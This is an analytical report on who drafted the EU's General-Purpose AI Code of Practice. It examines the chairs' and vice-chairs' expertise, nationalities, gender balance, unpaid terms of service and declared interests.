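| Matthias Samwald | Chair | 2 | Associate professor, Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Medical University of Vienna | Computer science, applied to medicine |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair | 2 | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI governance |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair | 2 | Independent systems designer | Systems design |
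| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | 3 | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila | Computer science |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair | 3 | Executive director, KIRA Center | AI governance |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair | 3 | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge | Computer science |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair | 4 | Fellow, Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centered AI, Stanford University | Politics and technology policy |
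| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair | 4 | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | AI governance |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair | 4 | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University | Computer science |

The last column gives each person's field of work, because most of the biographies do not include a degree subject. The Commission's text leaves the word "Foundation" out of the name of Bommasani's centre. The only current positions it lists for Anderljung are an adjunct fellowship at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and membership of an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Adjunct fellowships are usually part-time, so he probably had a main job that the Commission did not mention.

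### The four teams and their subjects

Working Group 1 had two subjects that called for different skills, and the AI Office appointed a separate pair for each. Oliver and Bommasani took transparency. Oliver has a doctorate in AI from MIT and 25 years of research experience in universities, industry and non-profit organisations. Bommasani studies how general-purpose models affect society. Their work required a good knowledge of how companies build these models. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* contains a form on which providers record details including a model's architecture, number of parameters and the energy used to train it.

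The copyright pair were both law professors. Peukert had worked on European and international copyright law for more than 25 years. Castets-Renard's work was broader and included AI law, privacy and the regulation of online platforms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) refers closely to the EU's copyright directives. It also specifies which version of the robots.txt standard a crawler must follow and when providers must adopt newer protocols. The two professors probably needed technical advice on these requirements, which their two colleagues in the group could have given them.

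Working Group 2 dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks, and Zacherl had the most direct experience of this. He had helped build the technical research team and the autonomous systems evaluation team at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Before that, he had worked at the AI company DeepMind on simulations for training AI systems. Ziosi was researching standards for the most advanced models and had worked on algorithmic bias during her doctorate.

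The match is less obvious for the group's chair. Samwald researches how to use AI to speed up science and improve medicine while keeping the systems safe and reliable. His biography does not mention testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. A background in biomedicine could still have been useful, because one of the main worries about advanced models is that they might help someone make a biological weapon. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) encourages safeguards that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

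The AI Office appointed Bengio, Rajkumar and Privitera to Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation. Bengio, the most famous appointee, shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Rajkumar had been a software engineer, an AI researcher and a senior adviser to the British technology secretary. Privitera founded the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin. He was also lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which had 75 expert co-authors and the support of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. That role gave him practice at the chairs' main task, turning many specialists' views into one text.

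None of the three had a stated background in information security, though the group's subject included cybersecurity. The finished Code has a commitment on this, which requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

Working Group 4 covered how providers organise themselves to manage risk. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament, where she worked on trade, foreign and technology policy, and she was a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. Anderljung researched AI regulation and the responsible development of the most advanced models. He had been deputy director of GovAI, a research organisation, and had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. Reuel worked on technical AI governance, meaning the technical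 tools and analysis that regulators and others need to oversee AI.

This team knew a lot about regulating companies but apparently less about running risk management inside one. The most relevant experience in the biographies is Anderljung's time as a senior consultant at the Swedish branch of EY, an accounting and consulting firm. The Commission did not describe what he did there.

In August 2024, Zenner and Kutterer recommended people with experience of committee work at European or international level. Four of the five chairs had similar experience, while the biography of the fifth, Samwald, mentions none. Peukert chaired the European Copyright Society in 2023/24. Oliver was co-founder and vice-president of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Bengio chaired the international report for which Privitera was lead writer, and Schaake had been an MEP.

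### Were they academics?

Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* introduced the appointees as "a diverse group of academics". Sorting them by their posts in September 2024 gives a more mixed picture:

| Type of post | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 4 | Bengio, Castets-Renard, Peukert, Samwald |
| Other university researcher or fellow | 3 | Bommasani, Schaake, Ziosi |
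| Doctoral candidate | 2 | Rajkumar, Reuel |
| Head of a research foundation | 1 | Oliver |
| Policy organisation | 2 | Anderljung, Privitera |
| Independent | 1 | Zacherl |

Nine of the thirteen were at universities, so the description is right for about two-thirds of them. This count goes by employer, so it includes Schaake, a university fellow who made her name in politics, and excludes Oliver, who has spent her career in research but worked for a foundation. Counting by career instead would exclude Schaake and include Oliver, and the total would still be nine.

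The word "academics" is more misleading about rank and experience. Only four of the thirteen were professors, and several had government experience. Schaake had been a legislator, while Rajkumar, Zacherl and Anderljung had all worked for the British government. Oliver was on the board of Spain's supervisory agency for AI.

*Europe gathers global experts to draft ‘Code of Practice’ for AI* (2024), a news article on the website of Oliver's institute, ELLIS Alicante, made the opposite mistake by calling the appointees "distinguished industry chairs and vice-chairs". Several had worked in industry earlier, but none of the biographies includes a current job at an AI company.

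In a joint statement in July 2025, the nine people responsible for the safety chapter called themselves independent AI experts with experience in "industry, academia, and policymaking". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the statement.

### Senior chairs and junior vice-chairs

The chairs were more senior than the vice-chairs. Three of the five chairs were professors, one directed a research foundation and the fifth was a former MEP. Castets-Renard was the only professor among the eight vice-chairs. At least two of the others had not finished their doctorates. Bommasani may have been a third, but the Commission did not give his degree or academic rank.

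This pattern fits the job. Well-known chairs gave the Code some standing with companies and governments, and people earlier in their careers were more likely to have time for the drafting. They may also have been closer to the research, since methods for testing advanced models were changing quickly in 2024 and doctoral students and postdocs do much of the detailed work in such fields.

The three groups on systemic risk lost some authority because none of their six vice-chairs was a professor. The vice-chairs had to deal with policy and legal staff at some of the world's richest companies, who could probably discount a doctoral student's view more easily than Bengio's. But job titles are a poor guide to experience in this group. Rajkumar, for example, was a doctoral candidate but had already co-founded a government institute.

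It is not known how the chairs and vice-chairs divided the work. The drafts list all their names but not who wrote which part, so the vice-chairs may have done most of the writing or little of it.

### Disciplines

Five of the thirteen were computer scientists, four worked on AI governance, and two were lawyers. The other two were Zacherl, a systems designer, and Schaake, whose background was in politics.

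Two appointees could be counted under either computer science or governance. Reuel was doing a doctorate in computer science, but on governance questions, and Bommasani worked at a centre for AI research and studied the technology's social effects. Depending on how these two are classified, between four and six of the thirteen were computer scientists. The announcement mentioned "computer science, AI governance and law", which is a fair summary of their fields.

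Both lawyers worked on copyright, so none of the nine people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter had a stated legal background. That chapter is the longest and contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments. Careful legal wording matters even in a voluntary code, because the Commission checks whether signatories keep to it. The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice during the drafting, which must have helped, although it also made those nine people more dependent on the office that had appointed them.

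### Shared backgrounds

Eight of the thirteen had an institution or a major project in common with at least one other appointee:

- Bengio, Privitera and Oliver had all worked on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, later renamed the International AI Safety Report. Bengio was its chair, which his biography omits, and Oliver was a member of its international advisory panel.
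- Rajkumar co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl was there at its beginning.
- Rajkumar had earlier been a researcher at Mila, the AI institute in Montréal that Bengio founded and directs.
- Bommasani, Schaake and Reuel were all at Stanford, the first two at its Institute for Human-Centered AI.

These ties vary in strength. Stanford is so large that a shared affiliation there does not show that people worked together, whereas a chair and a lead writer of the same report must have done so closely. Working Group 3 was the most tightly connected of the four, since Bengio had ties to both of his vice-chairs.

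The ties saved time. The chairs began work in October 2024 and published a full first draft on 14 November. They wrote in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that there had been "insufficient time to produce detailed proposals". Strangers would have needed some of those weeks to agree on basic terms. Bengio and Privitera had just reviewed much of the same evidence for the international report.

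The disadvantage is that people from the same few institutions may share assumptions and overlook the same things. The chairs' writing shows signs of a common outlook. One of the six drafting principles in the first draft was "support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem". In their joint statement of July 2025, the nine chairs who wrote the safety chapter held up the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, as a model for the AI Office. They praised its head-hunting team, its unusually high pay for technical staff and its fast recruitment. The statement does not mention that two of the nine had helped set up the institute. Their advice may have been good precisely because they had seen the approach work, but someone from a different background might have suggested a different model.

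Neither sign is very strong. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the drafters had to take international approaches into account, and the British institute's was among the most developed. Zenner and Kutterer also described AI safety as a "nascent" field, and in a small field any group of leading specialists will have ties to one another. Without the unpublished list of applicants, we can't tell whether the AI Office chose narrowly or had few kinds of candidates to choose from. Still, three appointees from one university is a lot in a group of thirteen. For the systemic-risk groups at least, the office seems to have accepted a narrower range of outlooks to get people who could start quickly.

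### Missing fields

The clearest gap in the appointees' expertise was in fundamental-rights law. Castets-Renard studies the effects of technology on human rights, but she was working on copyright. In the groups on systemic risk, Ziosi's research on algorithmic bias was the closest to that field.

The gap mattered because one of the hardest questions for Working Group 2 was whether harm to fundamental rights should count as a systemic risk that every provider of the most capable models must assess. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the second draft separated systemic risks from a weaker category of additional risks for providers to consider, and that Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, for moving large-scale illegal discrimination into the weaker category. The third draft made that change. A rights lawyer among the chairs might have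 resisted it, but the companies would have lobbied just as hard, and the chairs might have had other reasons for making it.

None of the biographies mentions work on child protection either, including work on child sexual abuse material, which Zenner and Kutterer had listed among the sensitive subjects the chairs would have to deal with. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, civil society organisations later complained that the third draft made measures against such material voluntary.

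The appointees' biographies also include no service on a standards committee, although Ziosi did research on standards. Nor do they include auditing, even though the Code is largely about how companies check their own work and document it for a regulator.

None of the thirteen had stated experience of building general-purpose models at a small European company. The independence criterion made this gap hard to avoid, because anyone still working for such a company would have had a financial interest in the result, though a former founder or engineer could have filled it. European developers such as Mistral could put their case to the chairs in the workshops for model providers, but smaller firms that only built on other companies' models had to rely on the plenary, where participants had much less chance to speak.

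Thirteen people could not have covered every relevant subject, and the plenary existed partly to supply the expertise they lacked. But its participants could only comment on drafts, and the chairs decided what to do with those comments.

### Objections to the line-up

Hardly anyone seems to have objected to these gaps when the Commission announced the names, and no published criticism of the group's mix of professions has come to light from autumn 2024. Digital Watch mentions three MEPs' concerns about the timing and the leaders' international expertise, but the MEPs asked their question before the office announced its choice.

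In April 2025, after the third draft, the legal scholar Martin Ebers objected in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that academics were leading the drafting, many of them without legal expertise or experience of technical standardisation. He added that standardisation experts had no meaningful part in the process. His main complaint was that no proper procedural rules governed the chairs' work, and he did not question their technical knowledge.

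Ebers was broadly right about the group's skills, though he put the number of experts at ten. He was less convincing about the consequences. He argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act, and gave two examples. The first, a requirement for outside experts to assess the riskiest models before release, came from the groups without lawyers. The second was a set of copyright measures, including an instruction to providers to check whether third parties had collected data with crawlers that obeyed robots.txt. Two law professors had led the work on the copyright measures, so if the draft did overreach, a lack of lawyers cannot be the whole explanation.

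Corporate Europe Observatory, which was looking for undue corporate influence, also did not criticise the chairs' backgrounds. It would probably have cited an obvious weakness in the choice of chairs if it had found one, but it had less reason to look for missing disciplines.

### Changes in membership

All thirteen served until the Code was finished. They signed the first draft in November 2024, are listed as authors on the third draft (Oliver et al.), and are named on the title pages of the final Code of July 2025 in the same roles the Commission had announced a little over nine months earlier. Oliver and Bommasani are named on the Transparency chapter, Peukert and Castets-Renard on the Copyright chapter, and the other nine on the Safety and Security chapter.

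That is a good record for unpaid work that overran its schedule by more than two months. It also meant companies and campaigners dealt with the same people throughout. But the title pages do not show how much each person contributed, so someone who had largely stopped taking part could still have been listed.

All thirteen presented the first draft together as a single document, but the European Commission describes the final Code as "three separately authored chapters". The transparency and copyright pairs, which had started out in one working group, each put their names to their own chapter. The nine people in the three groups on systemic risk merged their work into one chapter.

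## Nationality, place of work and gender: how balanced the group was

The Commission named geographical diversity and gender balance among its aims for the group, but it set no target for either. How geographically diverse the group was depends heavily on whether one counts nationality or place of work. On the day of the announcement, Kroet described the thirteen as experts "from the EU, US and Canada". Laura Caroli's analysis for CSIS, published after the first draft, mentions renowned experts "working in the United States, Canada, and the United Kingdom". Both descriptions are accurate. Kroet's matches the nationalities the Commission seems to have listed, while Caroli went by where people worked. The Commission listed nobody as British, but two of the thirteen were at British universities.

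The table shows nationality and place of work side by side, using the Commission's text as reprinted by IEU Monitoring. The last column gives the country of the institution where each person held a main post, though some may have lived elsewhere.

| Name | Role | Country listed | Country of main post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair | Spain | Spain |
| Alexander Peukert | Co-chair | Germany | Germany |
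| Matthias Samwald | Chair | Austria | Austria |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Canada | Canada |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair | Netherlands | United States |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair | Sweden | Unclear |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair | United States | United States |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair | France | Canada |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair | Italy and Germany | Germany |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair | Canada | United Kingdom |
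| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair | Germany | United States |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair | Germany | Unclear |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair | Italy | United Kingdom |

Adding these up, with gender included, gives the following totals:

| | All thirteen | Five chairs | Eight vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Citizens of other countries | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Main post in the EU | 4 | 3 | 1 |
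| Main post in North America or the UK | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Main post unclear | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Women | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Men | 8 | 3 | 5 |

### Nationality

Ten of the group's thirteen members were EU citizens, from seven member states: Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Three were German, or four counting Privitera, who is both German and Italian.

All seven of those countries had joined the EU by 1995. The thirteen that have joined since 2004, most of them in central and eastern Europe, had nobody in the group. Those thirteen, which include Poland and Romania, have about 100 million people, more than a fifth of the EU's population.

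Southern Europe was better represented. Oliver, Ziosi and Privitera were Spanish or Italian, though there was no one from Greece or Portugal. The smallest country on the list was Austria, with about nine million people, so the EU's small states were also missing.

The three people the Commission listed under countries outside the EU were an American and two Canadians, so the group's "geographical diversity" did not extend to Asia, Africa or Latin America.

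### Place of work

Four of the thirteen clearly worked in the EU: Oliver in Alicante, Peukert in Frankfurt, Samwald in Vienna and Privitera in Berlin. Seven worked in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom.

The other two are hard to place because the Commission gave no location for Zacherl and apparently left out Anderljung's main job. Castets-Renard is also a borderline case because she is a full professor at the University of Ottawa but, according to the university, also holds a chair at an AI institute in Toulouse. If all three counted as working in the EU, the total would rise from four to seven, a bare majority.

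Castets-Renard, Reuel, Schaake and Ziosi, who were EU citizens with their main posts outside the EU, account for most of the gap between the two counts. Nobody had moved from another continent to a post in the EU. Having EU citizens who worked abroad was convenient for the AI Office, because Zenner and Kutterer had recommended both strong EU representation and international experts, and a Dutch or German citizen at Stanford could count towards either.

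Three of the five chairs worked in the EU, but only one of the eight vice-chairs clearly did. Place of work varied just as much by subject. Seven of the nine people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter were EU citizens, but only Samwald and Privitera clearly worked in the EU. Working Group 4, on how companies govern risk internally, consisted of a Dutch, a Swedish and a German citizen, two of whom were at Stanford.

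### Gender

Five of the thirteen were women, or 38 percent. As a rough comparison, the EU's 2022 directive on company boards aims for women and men each to hold at least 40 percent of non-executive seats. Forty percent of thirteen is 5.2, so five is the closest whole number to that level. The most even split possible among thirteen people is seven to six, which the group would have reached with one more woman in place of a man.

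Women held two of the five chair posts and three of the eight vice-chair posts, so the AI Office did not confine them to the junior role. They were unevenly spread across the subjects, however. Women made up half of the chairs and vice-chairs in Working Group 1 and two-thirds in Working Group 4, but those in Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation, were all men.

Five of the thirteen were women. This is slightly short of gender balance, but the Commission came much closer to this aim than to an even spread across the EU. Women are a minority among AI researchers, so the group was probably more balanced than the field it came from. It is not known whether it was more balanced than the applicants.

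### The case for experts from outside the EU

Zenner and Kutterer made the fullest public case for foreign experts, arguing that much of the expertise was outside the EU. The appointments partly support this argument, because many of the Europeans chosen had themselves gone abroad. A rule that chairs must work in the EU would have excluded Schaake, Reuel and Ziosi as well as Bengio.

The European AI Office evidently wanted people from outside the EU to take part. In the call, it said meetings would be held online to make participation easier "from across and outside the European Union".

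Zenner and Kutterer also pointed out that the AI Act requires drafters to take international approaches into account. This is a weaker argument for foreign chairs, because the requirement in Article 56 concerns what the drafters consider and does not mention their nationality. The AI Office's own example of an international approach was the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers agreed by the G7 countries, which a European drafter could consult as easily as a foreign one. Observers could also contribute foreign experience. According to Caroli, the AI Office invited the AI safety institutes of other countries, the OECD and two UN agencies to observe the plenary.

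Their third argument, that well-known names would make foreign companies more willing to accept the Code, is hard to test because legal pressure also pushed companies to sign. The North American names did not win over the US government. Chatham House calls the government a staunch opponent of the EU's approach and quotes Vice President JD Vance, who called in February 2025 for a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it". Vance was attacking EU regulation of AI in general, and probably no choice of chairs would have changed his mind.

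In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) later attributed much of the Code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who "brought hands-on expertise and put in countless hours". Privitera was the only one of them who clearly worked in the EU. If Zenner is right, the AI Office gained a lot from recruiting abroad, though more from the work of little-known people than from famous names. However, he had argued for foreign experts from the start, and he offered no evidence about why particular companies signed.

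### The case for people who live under the rules

The opposing argument is that people who live under EU rules should shape them. This argument is familiar in Brussels, but nobody seems to have made it publicly against the chairs when the Commission announced them. The three MEPs who questioned the selection that September probably didn't object to foreigners as such, since Van Sparrentak and colleagues had asked for an international expert in their earlier question about the AI Office's director.

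The argument had mattered a year earlier, when the American economist Fiona Scott Morton withdrew from her appointment as the Commission's chief competition economist in 2023. Politico's *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026) attributes her withdrawal to criticism of her past consulting for companies including Microsoft and Apple, and to objections from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, to a candidate from outside the EU. It is therefore unclear whether her nationality alone would have been enough. She would also have joined the Commission's staff, while the chairs were unpaid outsiders with a task lasting several months. That difference may be why three North Americans attracted so little attention in 2024.

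The AI Office had used a version of this argument in the call. It required civil society and rightsholders' organisations to be present in the EU because the Code's commitments would not otherwise affect them. By that reasoning, a researcher in California was not affected either. The office could answer that it wanted these organisations for the interests they represented and the experts for their knowledge. That distinction is reasonable when experts only advise, but less convincing when they write the text and choose between those interests, as the chairs did.

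One reason to choose people who live under the rules to lead the drafting is that laws should answer to the citizens who elect the lawmakers. On that view nationality is the right measure, and the group passes fairly easily, with ten EU citizens out of thirteen. That is just short of the 80 percent minimum for people from the EU and four associated countries that now applies to the Commission's scientific panel on AI. The other reason is that people who work in a country know its companies, regulators and courts, and will notice when a rule fits them badly. For that, place of work matters more, and the group looks weak, especially on systemic risk.

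The practical objection is weaker for systemic risk than it would be for most EU rules. Nearly all the companies concerned were American or Chinese, and the drafters needed to know how those companies test and secure their models. Local knowledge mattered more for copyright, because the Code had to fit EU directives and the member states' own laws. The AI Office appointed a German professor in Frankfurt and a French professor with a second post in Toulouse for that part.

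### Thirteen seats and twenty-seven states

With thirteen chairs, the office could not have covered all 27 member states. Three seats went to North Americans, so it could have covered at most ten states. It covered seven, which is not a bad result by that measure.

The chairs took part as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. One of the two people drafting the copyright rules was a French citizen, but the French Senate's European affairs committee still issued its own opinion on the Code in May 2025, the *Avis politique relatif au code de bonnes pratiques* (2025). The European Commission replied that France and all the other member states had been closely involved in the drafting, including through the AI Board's working group on general-purpose models, and that the independent experts had carefully analysed the member states' comments.

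That is the closest thing to an official answer on how countries without a chair were heard. It matches the call, in which the AI Office promised to involve member states' representatives closely throughout. Malta has a representative on the Board, just as Germany does. But the Board's members, like the plenary, could only comment, and a government with few AI specialists would have found it harder to send useful comments in the short time between drafts.

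National quotas would have been a poor remedy. Zenner, writing about the scientific panel, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert ready to work on the most advanced AI. This problem would have been worse in a group of thirteen, where each working group on systemic risk had only three people to cover its subject.

It is fairer to ask whether the AI Office could have included someone from the countries that joined the EU since 2004, because none of the ten EU citizens it chose came from them. If it had shared out those ten seats in proportion to population, these countries would have had about two, and Germany would have had about two instead of three or four. Ten people drawn at random from the EU's population would include nobody from the newer member states about 8 percent of the time, so the result could be due to chance, but it would be a fairly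 unlikely one. However, AI researchers are not spread evenly across the population, and western Europe has more than its share of the best-known institutes.

The chairs should therefore be compared with the qualified applicants, but the AI Office has not published how many there were or their nationalities. If hardly anyone suitable applied from Poland, Romania or the Baltic states, the main problem was the short August call. If a dozen did, the office passed over all of them even though it listed geographical diversity among its priorities. The office could settle this without naming anyone by publishing the number of eligible applicants from each country.

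## Terms of service: no pay, personal capacity and declared interests

The terms of service probably affected both who applied and how the chairs worked. Anyone who read the call in August 2024 knew that the AI Office would not pay the chairs, that experts would take part as individuals and that candidates had to declare their interests. The office has since said little publicly about how it applied these terms, and most of the evidence comes from the chairs, their universities and two campaign groups.

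### Unpaid work and the overrun

In its call, the European AI Office stated that plenary participants would not be paid for their input and that chairs and vice-chairs would not be paid for "performing their role and tasks". The financial terms were the same even though a chair had to be available every week for eight months, while a plenary participant could miss a meeting or leave a draft unread. The call does not provide for travel costs, replacement teaching or research assistants.

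The job also lasted about a third longer than advertised. The chairs had agreed to serve from the kick-off plenary to the end of April 2025, about 30 weeks, but the European Commission announced the final Code on 10 July, just over 40 weeks after the kick-off. Goethe University Frankfurt, Alexander Peukert's employer, describes a "twelve-month process", presumably counting from the call.

None of the thirteen seems to have published a record of their hours, but the number of comments gives some indication of the workload. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, a total of 1,117 before any comments on the third. One person spending twenty minutes on each would need about ten working weeks to read them all once. The chairs could divide the reading by subject, but they also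 had to compare the comments and decide what to do about them.

The chairs had more to do than handle written comments. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes their work in the five weeks between the first two drafts. At working group meetings in the week of 18 November, four days after the first draft came out, they answered participants' questions and asked their own through online polls. They also held provider workshops and presented the draft at meetings with other EU bodies, including one on 27 November.

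A more detailed record exists only for Peukert. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries from 8 November 2024 to 27 June 2025 and leaves out the plenaries and workshops that the Commission hosted. Six meetings took place in February 2025, while the chairs were working on the third draft. Eight were in person outside Frankfurt, in cities including Athens, Paris and Glasgow. Some of these were conferences that a copyright scholar might have attended anyway.

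Peukert's workload may not have been typical. He and Céline Castets-Renard handled copyright between them, while nine people shared the work on systemic risk. A source at an AI governance non-profit also told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry's resistance on other subjects was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

### Who bore the cost

If each of the thirteen worked one day a week for 40 weeks, the total would be 520 working days, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. If each worked half-time, it would be nearly six years. One day a week is probably an underestimate for some of them, given Zenner's remark about the vice-chairs' "countless hours".

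For most of the nine who held university posts, the university probably paid for that time through a salary or stipend that continued during the drafting. Professors usually have some freedom to do this kind of public service. Doctoral candidates have less, and the work may have delayed Nitarshan Rajkumar's and Anka Reuel's theses. Alexander Zacherl, whom the Commission listed as independent and without an employer, is the most likely to have given up income, though he may have had support that he did not make public.

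The best argument for not paying the chairs is that it removed a financial tie to the Commission. The AI Office had an interest in finishing the Code on time and getting companies to sign it, and the chairs might have wanted to write something that made either less likely. A chair who depended on a fee from the office would have had a reason to avoid that conflict. Critics also found it harder to dismiss unpaid professors as writers for hire. The office was in a hurry, so not having to negotiate thirteen contracts probably helped too.

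I find this argument only moderately convincing. States pay judges so that they will not depend on anyone else for money, and few people think the salary makes judges obedient. A flat fee, agreed in advance and paid regardless of what the text said, would have given the Commission little influence over the chairs. The office already had influence in other ways, since it had appointed them, gave them legal advice and ran the process. Unpaid chairs also had to get their income elsewhere, and the Commission had no say over where it came from.

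The lack of pay had a larger effect when combined with the independence criterion. AI companies could easily have lent the office experienced staff, but those people had a financial interest in the result. Lawyers in private practice, auditors and security consultants would have lost months of fees, and many of them have AI companies as clients. The candidates who could meet both conditions mostly had employers that would pay them while they did public service, in practice universities, research foundations and policy non-profits. Twelve of the thirteen appointees, all but Zacherl, had posts of this kind.

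The lack of pay may partly explain why nobody in the group had a stated background in auditing. A modest allowance for people without an employer's support would have cost little and might have attracted candidates with more practical compliance experience.

### Taking part as individuals

The European AI Office wrote in the call that academics and other independent experts would take part "as individuals rather than as representatives of their respective organisation". This sentence is in the rules on joining the plenary, not in the section on selecting chairs, but it evidently applied to the chairs too, because the office recruited them from the same category of people.

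Because the chairs served in a personal capacity, their employers did not gain a seat. Stanford could not replace Reuel with someone it preferred, and it did not have to defend what she wrote. Chairs had no duty to represent their employers and could take positions their employers disliked.

The terms of the call also affected transparency. Organisations had to be in the EU's register of lobbyists to join the plenary, but individual experts could join even if their employers were not in it. This matters little for a law faculty but more for a think tank or a campaigning non-profit, because registered organisations must publish information about their funding and lobbying. Some of the appointees' employers may have registered anyway, but the call did not require it.

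Serving in a personal capacity did not change who paid a chair's salary. An employer with a stake in the outcome does not need to give instructions, because its staff usually know what it would dislike. The AI Office also could not have checked whether a chair had discussed a clause with a superior. The rule stated whom the chairs spoke for, and only the independence test could address their other loyalties.

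For the university staff, the employer's direct stake was fairly small. The AI Act does not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so most university work falls outside the duties the Code spells out. But universities also had an indirect stake. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists support for cooperation among its drafting principles, for example by encouraging academics, civil society and other outsiders to help collect evidence about models, which benefits people who study models for a living. Almost every qualified candidate would have shared this interest, so the office could not have excluded everyone who had it without losing the expertise it needed.

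Policy non-profits are a harder case because they depend on grants and donations from people or organisations that may have views on how strictly governments should regulate AI. Some critics objected to appointees' links to philanthropic funders or to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. The call required candidates to declare "indirect" interests, which could include an employer's funding, but the office did not explain how far back candidates had to trace that funding.

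Nuria Oliver was tied to a public authority as an independent member of the board of Spain's supervisory agency for AI. National authorities already had their own route into the process through the AI Board. They also had a small stake in the part of the Code that Oliver led, since the third draft committed providers to give the AI Office documentation, which it might request on behalf of a national authority. But a regulator's interest in information is public rather than commercial, and an independent board member does not speak for the Spanish government. The European Commission disclosed the position on the day it announced her appointment.

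### The independence test and the known ties

The call ruled out any interest that "could affect" a chair's impartiality, so a candidate could fail the independence test without having shown any bias. Applied literally, this would have excluded nearly everyone with a research grant or a former employer in the industry, so the AI Office must have read it more narrowly. The only public hint about how it did so is the chairs' remark in the third draft about the absence of financial interests, which doesn't explain how the office treated other interests.

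Zacherl's past employment at DeepMind, which Google owns, is the most direct tie to a model provider in the Commission's biographies. A former job is not in itself a financial interest, though it would be if he had kept shares or had an agreement to return. There is no public evidence of either. His experience was also useful to a group that had to know how such companies test their models.

Oliver had also worked in industry. ELLIS Alicante's undated profile, *Nuria Oliver*, lists earlier posts at Microsoft Research, Telefónica and Vodafone. Microsoft later signed the Code, but she had left all three companies before her appointment. The profile also mentions that she advises numerous institutions, universities and companies, without naming them. This work would have mattered for the Code mainly if it included advising a model provider. Nothing suggests that it did, but a published declaration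 would have settled the question.

Marietje Schaake wrote a column for the *Financial Times* and sat on the boards of several non-profits. Newspaper publishers had a lot to gain from strict copyright rules, but she led the group on companies' internal governance and had no responsibility for copyright. Her book *The Tech Coup* criticised the power of technology companies. Openly held views are different from a private interest, though a provider might have argued that hers affected her impartiality. A rule against such views would favour experts who had never said anything in public.

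Peukert had belonged to the copyright committee of GRUR, a German intellectual property association, since 2004, and was a founding member of the European Copyright Society. He discussed the first and second drafts with members of the society in December 2024 and February 2025, in meetings that Goethe University Frankfurt lists publicly. Consulting fellow specialists was a sensible way to test a legal text, but plenary participants outside the society did not have the same access to him.

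There is no public evidence that the AI Office asked any of the thirteen to give up an outside interest. The biographies present Oliver's board seat and Schaake's column and board memberships as current, with no note that either would suspend them. The office may have judged that none of the declared ties had to be given up, which is plausible given those that are known.

The Commission was more open about a later appointment, though the appointee's ties were far larger. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, was to suspend his participation in several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027. The Commission also announced safeguards for the period after he leaves. Critics were not satisfied. In Transparency International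 EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, a campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory alleged that Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of stock in AI companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory also investigated the drafting of the Code and made no comparable allegation against any of the chairs. This is some evidence in the chairs' favour, because the group was looking for conflicts of interest and found some among the contractors. But it apparently had no access to the chairs' declarations.

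Candidates declared their interests when they applied, nearly eleven months before the Code was finished. The call includes no duty to update the declaration, no procedure for a chair to step back from a particular subject and no restriction on working for a provider afterwards. Under its terms, a chair who received a job offer from an AI company in spring 2025 would not have had to report it. The office may have added such duties when it appointed the chairs, but if so it did not publish them.

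### The unpublished declarations

The AI Office wrote in the call that the declarations and CVs of the appointed chairs "might be made publicly available". It seems to have decided not to publish them. No declaration from any of the thirteen is known to have been published on the Commission's website or released in response to a request for documents. The public got short biographies instead, which describe past employment but would not normally mention shares, consultancy fees or research grants.

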